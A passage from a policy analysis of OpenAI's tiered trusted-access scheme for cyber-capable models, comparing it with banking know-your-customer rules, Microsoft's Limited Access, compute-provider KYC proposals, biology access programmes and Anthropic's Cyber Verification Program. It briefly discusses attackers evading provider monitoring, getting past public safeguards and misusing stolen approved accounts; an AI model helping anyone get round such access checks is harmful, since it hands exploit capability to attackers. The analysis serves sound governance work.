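The figures on attacks would have to come from outside the AI companies. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's data, notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid its monitoring. OpenAI has the same blind spot. If it reported next year that misuse had fallen by half, the cause could be a better gate or attackers moving to a model that nobody monitors. National agencies such as the NCSC investigate attacks whichever model was used, so they could distinguish between these explanations if they recorded the model whenever they could identify it.

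Comparing the results side by side would show which route is easiest for an attacker. If a false application took three weeks and getting past the public model's safeguards took six hours, OpenAI should improve those safeguards before it asks defenders for another document. If the public safeguards held for months while thieves took over approved accounts every week, OpenAI should spend the money on login security and monitoring instead.

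## Redrawing the tiers when stronger models arrive

A tier defined by a particular model can go out of date when an ordinary model catches up with it, which leaves the restriction protecting very little, or when a new specialised model surpasses it, which leaves approved defenders without the best help available. Both happened to GPT-5.5-Cyber within about three months. Providers of tiered access should plan for revisions from the start, because each revision can give or remove access for people who have changed nothing themselves.

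### Nine months of GPT-5.5-Cyber

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Effect on approved users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Releases the preview | They get a model that refuses less than GPT-5.5 |
| 22 June 2026 | Releases the full version | They get a more capable model as well |
| 10 August 2026 | Announces Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | They keep GPT-5.5-Cyber but must apply separately for Red |
| 5 November 2026 | Gives notice of the model's retirement | They can still use it, but by late November newcomers cannot |
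| 1 February 2027 | Plans to remove it from the API | Their software must use another model |

The June version outscored GPT-5.5 on every test OpenAI published with it. On SEC-bench Pro, which involves long searches for vulnerabilities in complex software, it scored 69.8%, against 63.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI announced no new vetting for existing users, and the model's API name still ended in "preview" months later. Approvals OpenAI gave in May for a more permissive model therefore seem to have carried over to a June version that was better at writing exploits. This was convenient for customers, but it meant the risk grew without a new decision on access.

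The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was OpenAI's most advanced cyber model for only seven weeks. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed far more of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's refusal test, and even the general model GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI already called GPT-5.5-Cyber "legacy" on its troubleshooting page that month.

A provider deciding whether a tier is out of date should run the old and new models through the same version of a test, because published scores may not be comparable. OpenAI found in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. But GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, while ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November. OpenAI was using a new version of the test by November, which probably explains the lower score.

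### From three levels to Blue and Red

All three levels in May took their names from GPT-5.5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the names were out of date after nine weeks. In August OpenAI named the tiers after kinds of work instead:

- Standard access, which needs no approval, replaced default GPT-5.5.
- Daybreak Blue replaced GPT-5.5 with TAC. It relaxes the safeguards on general models for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches.
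- Daybreak Red took over from GPT-5.5-Cyber as the top level. It adds the specialised models, for penetration testing, red teaming and developing exploits.

There are still three levels, although OpenAI counts only the two that need approval.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the new tiers under 7 August, three days before the public announcement. Each tier came with an alias, a name that software can use in place of a particular model's name. Requests to the Red alias went to GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI could later point the alias at a newer model without customers having to rewrite their software.

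Middle-level access seems to have carried over to Daybreak Blue, since some people who lost Blue in the August verification error had held their access since before the name existed. Top-level access did not carry over, so customers with GPT-5.5-Cyber needed separate approval for Red, even though OpenAI presented that model as part of the tier.

The change was harder on people working alone. In August, OpenAI described Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, it accepted applications for Red only from organisations. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. OpenAI's account rules in May had implied that some individuals could use its most permissive models. Any independent researcher who had GPT-5.5-Cyber on that basis now has no ordinary way to get its successors.

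### Which models each tier covered in late November

By late November, users could no longer tell from a tier's name which models it would help them with. This table, simplified from the one on OpenAI's help page, lists general models in the first three rows and specialised ones in the last three.

| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
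| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

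When OpenAI created Blue in August, the tier relaxed the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship. By late November, Blue on its own relaxed them for only four of the nine general models in the table, and for none of the GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 models. Blue therefore covers a shrinking share of OpenAI's strongest models, although OpenAI has not withdrawn anything Blue originally covered.

People with Blue can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with the standard safeguards. An analyst studying malware must therefore choose between this stronger model and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refuses less. The choice may hardly matter for reviewing ordinary code, because the standard safeguards allow most of that work. It matters more for unfamiliar malware, where the analyst may need both the stronger model and fewer refusals.

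In August, Alex Goller of Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue fixed the problem that had kept Hugging Face's responders from using frontier models while they responded to the July break-in. That problem has partly returned for teams with only Blue. They could use GPT-6 Sol in an emergency, but anything newer in the Sol or Astra lines would have standard safeguards for them.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the difference. As of 21 November, its help page stated that OpenAI was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. According to a later version of the page, Blue users get them if their organisation also has Red. This helps a bank that wants Red for six testers and Blue for the rest of its security staff, but not a small firm or an independent researcher with only Blue. The change doesn't cover either GPT-6.2 model.

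### What the High and Critical ratings trigger

OpenAI tightened Blue at the same time as its model ratings changed. Until August, it had rated every model in the scheme High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release.

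On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With suitable tools and access, a Critical model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. A High model might do no more than make existing kinds of attack easier to carry out on a large scale.

The rating did not keep Astra from the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The main effect on trusted access was to raise the approval a customer needs before OpenAI relaxes those protections:

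| Rating and example | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals on a general model | Specialised cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | No approval needed | Blue or Red | Red |
| Critical: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | No approval needed | Red | Red, plus approval for the model |

OpenAI doesn't present this as a rule, but these models fit it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

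OpenAI could reasonably require a further approval inside Red. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about one and a half times GPT-5.6-Cyber's score. In tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, it produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison probably overstates the gain between cyber models, because Sol is a general model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. A criminal group could afford several at that price, so a mistaken approval could do more harm than in August, even if the customer is just as trustworthy.

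The separate approval may be temporary, since International Business Times reported that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers in the weeks after its launch on 5 November. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* adds that GPT-5.6-Cyber became available to every Red customer that same day. OpenAI seems to release each specialised model to a small group first and widen access later, which lets it find problems while few people are exposed to them. As of late November, customers still needed the separate approval. OpenAI could make the next expansion more predictable by tying it to a published condition, such as a period of monitored use without a serious incident, rather than to the passage of time.

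OpenAI added limits to GPT-6 Cyber on requests that could severely harm infrastructure and essential services. But a power company defending critical infrastructure may need to make those requests to test its own protective relays, and companies like it were the intended users of the May preview. In June, OpenAI said it planned to work with eligible infrastructure operators on safeguards tailored to their systems. The natural way to do this is to create a separate group for these defenders, in which each approval covers specific plants and equipment and relaxes the limits only there. This would be slow to set up for each operator, but it would give the power company useful access without giving a software firm in the same tier the means to attack a grid.

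### Carrying approvals over or vetting again

OpenAI's decision to vet GPT-5.5-Cyber customers again for Red is easier to defend on security grounds than Anthropic's decision to carry its Glasswing members over. An approval is a judgement that a customer can be trusted with a certain level of capability, and GPT-5.6-Cyber was both more skilled and more permissive than GPT-5.5-Cyber. Reapproval also lets the provider catch changes in a customer's staff or business.

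The wait for approval burdens customers who were honest all along. A testing firm that had planned a client's project around the new model might have to postpone the project while OpenAI considered its application. OpenAI reduced this disruption by letting customers use GPT-5.5-Cyber while they waited for Red.

Full vetting also takes a lot of reviewer time when strong models arrive every few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 500 approved organisations and needs four hours to review each. One reviewer would take 50 working weeks, by which time several newer models might be out. At 30 minutes per organisation, the same work would take just over six weeks.

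The shorter review can be nearly as good if it concentrates on what has changed. A company's registration and its administrator's identity will usually be the same as three months earlier, so the provider can carry those checks over. It should reassess whether the work needs the stronger model and check the account's record for any cause for concern. The provider didn't have that record at the first review, and it should help a careful customer more than another copy of a business certificate would. The full four-hour review could then be kept for newcomers and accounts with unexplained warnings.

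### Tying a tier to a model or to a kind of work

A tier tied to one model is easy to understand. A customer approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber knew which model it could use, and OpenAI knew which model it had judged safe for that customer. But each better model requires a new tier, and perhaps a new application.

A tier tied to a kind of work lasts longer, but the help it provides can change without notice. Malware analysis has been on the list for Blue since August. A team approved for that work in August had reduced refusals on OpenAI's flagship model, but in November the same team no longer had them for the same work. Applicants who read only the tier's description would miss this change.

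Aliases have the opposite problem, because they can give customers a more capable model than they were approved for. If the Red alias had switched to GPT-6 Cyber on launch day, every customer using it would have received a Critical model with approval only for a High one. OpenAI avoided this. By late November, it was instructing developers to choose the model and the access level in separate settings, and choosing Red does not give anyone GPT-6 Cyber.

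OpenAI also changed the default for requests that omit the access setting. With earlier models, these requests ran at the highest tier available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they get standard safeguards. The new default is safer because a developer who forgets the setting gets an unexpected refusal and can correct the request, instead of accidentally running an agent with reduced safeguards.

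It is probably best for OpenAI to approve customers for a kind of work and, with each new model, publish which tiers will include it and why. OpenAI could also promise that every tier will include a model released within the past six months. It could then keep GPT-6.2 Astra out of Blue for as long as it thought necessary, and Blue customers would know that their tier would not fall steadily further behind.

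### Keeping or retiring the older permissive model

OpenAI gave customers 88 days' notice, just under three months, that it would remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for specialised versions of general models, but says it may remove preview models with much shorter notice, such as two weeks. The full version still had "preview" in its API name, so customers had no firm promise of longer notice. OpenAI's help pages give no separate date for Codex.

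The recommended replacement is "the most capable cyber model available to you". For a customer with Red, that is at least GPT-5.6-Cyber. A customer with only its old GPT-5.5-Cyber approval may have no other cyber model available, because neither standard access nor Blue includes one. Such a customer should apply for Red well before February, since OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI has good reasons to retire the model. It must monitor every permissive model that stays online and protect it from theft, and this one now offers Red customers little that its successors lack. But a firm that built a testing routine around GPT-5.5-Cyber will have to check that the routine works with a model that behaves differently, and it will no longer be able to repeat an old test exactly to see whether a client's repairs have held.

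A provider could instead make an older permissive model available to the tier below. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, they may have caught up with GPT-5.5-Cyber by February. Denying it to verified Blue users would then protect few people. Those users include the independent researchers who cannot apply for Red and now have no permissive model from OpenAI.

The main objection is that GPT-5.5-Cyber would write a live attack for anyone holding a stolen Blue account, and there are probably many more Blue accounts than Red ones. OpenAI could test the idea before February by offering the model to a few hundred individuals with hardware keys and a clean record. If their accounts produced no more confirmed misuse than those of existing users, OpenAI would have grounds to let them keep access.

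## Comparing the scheme with earlier know-your-customer checks

OpenAI borrowed the term KYC from banking when it described its checks on defenders in April 2026. A bank's KYC check involves much more than looking at a passport, so it is a useful standard for judging both GPT-5.5-Cyber's access controls and earlier attempts to vet the customers of AI and cloud companies.

### What a bank has to do

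Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe the duties that US law places on financial institutions. They amount to five parts:

1. Identification: the bank establishes who the customer is and, for a company, which people own or control it.
2. Risk assessment: the bank judges how likely the customer is to launder money or finance terrorism.
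3. Closer scrutiny: the bank investigates riskier customers more thoroughly.
4. Continuing monitoring: the bank watches how the customer uses the account.
5. Reporting: the bank tells the government about suspicious activity, because the law requires it to.

Suppose a company that says it imports furniture opens a bank account. The bank checks the registration, finds that the owner lives in a country with weak financial controls, asks where the starting capital came from, and accepts the answer. A year later, the company is receiving ten times as much money without buying any more furniture. If the bank finds this suspicious, it has to report it, even if the company is a profitable customer.

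The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers then split their money into smaller amounts to avoid being reported. This practice, called structuring, later became a crime.

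The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

### Facial recognition at Microsoft

Facial recognition software that unlocks an office door for an employee can also identify a protester in a crowd. In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that new customers would have to apply before using facial recognition in Azure, its cloud service. Under the policy, called Limited Access, existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose the features.

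Microsoft restricted only some of its face-analysis tools. Anyone could still use software that detects whether a picture contains a face, but customers needed approval to identify the person or to check whether two pictures showed the same one. Microsoft ended general access to tools said to infer emotion, age or gender, but kept them for controlled purposes such as helping people with disabilities. OpenAI's three levels also sort uses by sensitivity, so that part of its design was not new in 2026.

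Microsoft grants access at its sole discretion and accepts only "managed" customers, those already working directly with one of its account teams. This helps Microsoft identify customers, but it excludes start-ups that have a harmless use and no account manager. For risk assessment, customers must choose from a list of permitted use cases. Microsoft bans use by or for US police departments. Its published terms do not describe continuous monitoring, though customers may have to reconfirm their details periodically.

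As of May 2026, Microsoft still limited its Azure Face service to managed customers and partners (*What is the Azure Face service?*). Microsoft has also used the same registration process for other products, including synthetic voices and modified content filters on Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. Modifying a filter for an approved customer is close to what OpenAI did with the middle tier of TAC. Microsoft's list of these products is undated, so it does not show which company did this first.

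### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Egan and Heim wanted to apply banks' know-your-customer checks to companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. Customers would go through the checks only if they used about as much computing power as it took to train models such as GPT-4. The paper put the cost of training GPT-4 at an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have affected very few customers in 2023.

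The provider would collect a company's registration, directors and owners, and a general description of its project. It would watch for a sudden increase in computing power or a pattern of use that did not match the description. The government would define high-risk profiles, such as a customer with unclear funding, and the provider would have to report any matches. This proposal has all five parts of the bank's check, including the legal duty.

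Providers already count the hours of chip use for billing, so they would not need to read their customers' data. However, they would find it hard to confirm what a customer was using the chips for. A customer could also divide a large project among several providers to stay below the threshold, much as people had divided their bank deposits. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to detect this.

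The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a related rule in January 2024, acting partly on a January 2021 executive order that called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that companies would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report some training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS, the department's export control agency, said the rule would also allow special measures to restrict attackers' access to American cloud services.

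The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics considered KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, including those that protect customers' data.

Neither plan would have done much about misuse of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both mainly addressed who could train a powerful model, while OpenAI's scheme controls who can use an existing one. An attacker who asks a model for an exploit needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training and does not have to rent any of it from a cloud company. *Comprehensive AI governance* considers whether cloud companies could spot very heavy use, such as running a model for a long time to find vulnerabilities, but argues that such use probably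 would not stand out reliably from ordinary work.

### OpenAI's identity check for developers

In April 2025, OpenAI described a check called Verified Organisation for developers seeking API access to some of its upcoming advanced models. The check required a government-issued identity document from a supported country, according to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025). OpenAI said the check was meant to reduce unsafe use of its models.

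As Singh described it, the check covered identification and little else. TAC added questions about the applicant's work and, for companies, a business check.

The developer check also had a problem that later affected TAC. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, CHENCHAOHSUN asked for help on OpenAI's forum after a verification locked, which the user blamed on a language mismatch in the document-reading software. The user was told that OpenAI did not support retries and that support staff could not reset the result. The same rule did more harm to honest users under TAC, because they needed the model for security work, while the developer could keep using the existing models and might get some of the newer ones later without verification.

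By October 2026, OpenAI had turned the check into a procedure for many products. Advertisers, for example, need business verification but not an identity check. Applicants may now retry or appeal if their notice offers that option.

### Trusted access in biology

OpenAI had planned access controls for biology before it started TAC. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. At that level, a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a biological or chemical threat.

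OpenAI planned to have its models give the public general explanations of biology but not step-by-step laboratory instructions. This inconveniences a vaccine researcher who needs those instructions after a failed experiment, so OpenAI said it was developing a way to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful" models.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* put this into practice for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI looked at each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users could get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked answers associated with weapons and monitored for abuse. Institutions had to request an application through their account representative, which favoured existing customers, as Microsoft's policy did.

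OpenAI followed with a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, on 16 April 2026, two days after launching GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering GPT-Rosalind to selected enterprise customers through trusted access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* also announced a free plugin that researchers without approval for the model can use to connect OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

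OpenAI has since extended access to GPT-Rosalind to selected government and allied partners working on public health and defence against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The model came out of preview on 11 September and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Organisations cannot get access by payment alone (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

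The biology scheme now looks much like Daybreak. Organisations can apply for trusted access to use OpenAI's general models for biology, or apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. On the form for the general models, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants provide proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply. They must also have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. This test is useful in biology, where it is easy to see, for example, that a cancer study fits a cancer institute's mission. A security testing firm's mission is to break into computers, so the same test would not distinguish its authorised jobs from its unauthorised ones.

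The biology form covers the risk of dishonest insiders more fully than a login check can. Applicants are asked to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. This resembles a bank's duty to report, except that the duty comes from a contract and the report goes to OpenAI, which decides what to do with it.

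*BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of how models refuse dangerous biology questions. It supports giving users different levels of access, but finds that nobody in AI has systematically used institutional checks to assign them. It lists shared logins, forged credentials, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent as obstacles. It would keep restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers.

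### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has an application route for security professionals that began separately from the invitations to Project Glasswing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a free programme with one level of access. The programme lifted blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, for approved applicants. Ransomware development and mass data theft stayed blocked for everyone.

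The programme has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is much more specific than OpenAI's help pages about what evidence an applicant needs. Everyone goes through an identity or business check and describes their security work. For Red Team Access, which allows authorised penetration testing, Anthropic also asks for proof of competence:

- An established testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE catalogue.
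- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs public information about its services and a recent client reference or redacted report.
- A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

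Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, but a three-person firm that registered eight months ago can at least tell that it should wait. It cannot tell this from OpenAI's published rules. The drawback of these conditions is that a talented new firm may have to wait even if it would use the model responsibly.

Anthropic also comes closer to the bank's practice of investigating risky customers more thoroughly. It considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

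An approved company can have up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, the top tier. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit. This discourages careless sharing, but an administrator who adds one person too many during an emergency could cut off the whole security team.

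Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data by default so that people can review what its software flags, though organisations with an existing exemption can use Zero Data Retention. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access, the lowest tier, will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived API keys.

In July, Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. Under the current rules, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This is better than the single attempt OpenAI allowed in the summer, and it suits people who have found better evidence. It helps less if the original evidence was good enough, because a new application does not require anyone to explain or correct the first decision.

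### The schemes side by side

The GPT-5.5-Cyber row describes the May preview. The rows for Anthropic and for biology describe the latest published rules.

| Scheme | Who is checked | Evidence | What approval unlocks | Later monitoring | Who can refuse | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Limited Access, 2022 | Managed customers and partners | Registration and a permitted use case | Facial identification and verification | Possible renewed checks of customer details | Microsoft | None in the published terms |
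| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Customers renting enough power to train leading models | Company records, owners and purpose | Large amounts of computing power | Changes in use, with reports to the government | The provider, under government rules | None among the listed requirements |
| Commerce Department's proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Proof of identity | A cloud account | Reports of some large AI training | The provider, with possible government restrictions | Not settled, since the rule was still a proposal in March 2025 |
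| OpenAI's developer check, 2025 | Organisations using the API | Government identity document | Certain advanced models | None specific to the check | OpenAI | No retries at first, later only if offered |
| OpenAI's trusted access in biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and insider controls | General models for biology work, with GPT-Rosalind separate | OpenAI's monitoring and 24-hour notice from customers | OpenAI | None described |
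| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Identity or business check, plus proof of competence for red teams | Fewer blocks on Claude models, depending on the tier | Stored data and human review by default | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | New application after seven days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, May 2026 | Defenders of critical infrastructure | "Stronger verification", without published details | A model trained to refuse less | Checks for misuse and approved scope | OpenAI | None described |

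### What OpenAI combined in May

The access scheme for GPT-5.5-Cyber combined graded permissions on closely related models, a separately trained permissive model, and mandatory account security. All three had appeared before 7 May, at least as announcements.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, outlined a three-tier scheme for cyber models. In the middle tier, a model could write a proof of concept for a vulnerability but could not plan a detailed attack on a named target. OpenAI drew a very similar line for GPT-5.5 with TAC in its May demonstration. *Asymmetry by Design* reserves the top tier for organisations that are important and secure enough to be trusted with it, such as makers of operating systems, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to the task when choosing users for its top tier.

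Among the schemes in the table, the May preview is the earliest to combine tiers, a permissive model and an account security rule, although the rule did not apply until June. OpenAI had already combined the first two in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, and it announced the rule a week before the preview. A developer may have made similar private arrangements with invited customers earlier, so the dates don't establish that the preview was the first scheme of its kind.

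The features make sense together because they depend on one another. A permissive model makes an approved account more attractive to thieves, so its owner needs a stronger login. The middle tier lets OpenAI offer something useful to defenders it does not trust with the most permissive model.

Tiered access may not need a separately trained model, however. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its general models by tier, and in its own test this was enough to stop Claude Opus 5.5 from being blocked under Red Team Access. OpenAI's general models refuse too much of this work for that approach. A developer whose general model refuses less could create similar tiers with filters alone, but would then rely on those filters to restrict all other users.

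### Where the banking analogy fails

The access controls for GPT-5.5-Cyber include versions of most parts of a bank's know-your-customer check. OpenAI identifies applicants, assesses their risk, asks for more evidence at the top tier and monitors accounts afterwards. Banks must also report suspicious activity by law. OpenAI has no equivalent legal duty, though it says it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases in biology.

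Banks send their reports of unusual activity to the same agency, FinCEN. If a customer moves money in slightly odd ways at three banks, FinCEN can combine the reports even though none of the banks sees the whole pattern. By contrast, if OpenAI bans a reseller for passing strangers' requests through an approved account, nothing in either company's published rules requires it to warn Anthropic. The reseller could apply to Anthropic the next day with no record of the ban there.

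Banks also have a supervisor that can punish them for weak checks. OpenAI wrote its own access criteria and decides whether it has followed them. In April, it did give GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain to examine the model's abilities and safeguards. But testing a model doesn't show whether the company admitted an impostor or rejected an honest defender, as inspecting a sample of applications could.

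A law for cyber models would be harder to write than one for cash. A cash rule can set a limit of $10,000, but no number separates a dangerous exploit from a harmless one, because the difference often depends on whether the target's owner consented. Closing a customer's account also cannot recover an exploit the customer has already copied.

A legal duty would not guarantee good checks either. Banks have had one for decades, but criminals still hide behind shell companies. Compliance also costs American institutions billions of dollars. An AI company would probably pass such costs on to its customers, and they would be harder for a small testing firm to absorb than for a bank.

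### Who should set the rules

As long as nobody else sets the criteria, OpenAI decides centrally who can use its own models for defense, although it argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they can act faster than regulators. The Commerce Department published its cloud proposal three years after the executive order that called for it, and still had not finished the rule 14 months later. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber as its leading cyber model in seven weeks. A regulation that named particular models or abilities would often be out of date before it took effect. Also, when each company decides for itself, a defender whom OpenAI wrongly rejects can still apply to Anthropic.

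BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, supports giving trusted defenders early access to advanced security models. It wants companies and the government to develop a voluntary process for releasing such models in stages. This would make releases more predictable without creating a regulator, but companies could still ignore the process when it became inconvenient, and the early history of bank reporting suggests that some would.

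Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, argues for replacing ad hoc or preferential releases with a standard framework that has public eligibility rules. It compares these rules to policies on how researchers should report vulnerabilities, which are public even though the details of a flaw may stay secret. The comparison is a good answer to the worry that publishing the criteria would help attackers.

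In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call TAC and Project Glasswing important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a federal programme. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that even well-meant tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders unless the company designs them clearly and fairly. It also warns that tiers could lead to lawsuits. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says regulators should set minimum standards for verification and incident reporting. It found no binding verification regime for access to models as of September 2026.

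Government involvement does not always make the rules clearer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses the US executive order of June 2026, which foresees voluntary government previews of advanced models and a classified threshold for which models qualify. RUSI is concerned that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics and into national security. A classified government list would not help an applicant who can't read OpenAI's criteria.

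One reasonable approach would be to standardise the parts of the check that change slowly and leave the rest to companies. Proof of a testing firm's registration and competence is much the same whichever model the firm wants to use, and so is the need for a secure login, a reason for rejection and a way to correct mistakes. Companies could still decide which models belong in each tier and refuse customers they distrusted. A testing firm would prepare its evidence once instead of separately for each provider.

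AI companies could share reports of confirmed misuse to help catch resellers who move from one company to another. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government explain how cloud providers can share information without breaking competition law, and AI companies would need similar guidance. They would also need a quick way to correct errors, because a mistaken entry in a shared list could shut a defender out of every leading cyber model. At present, a defender whom OpenAI bans by mistake can still use Claude.
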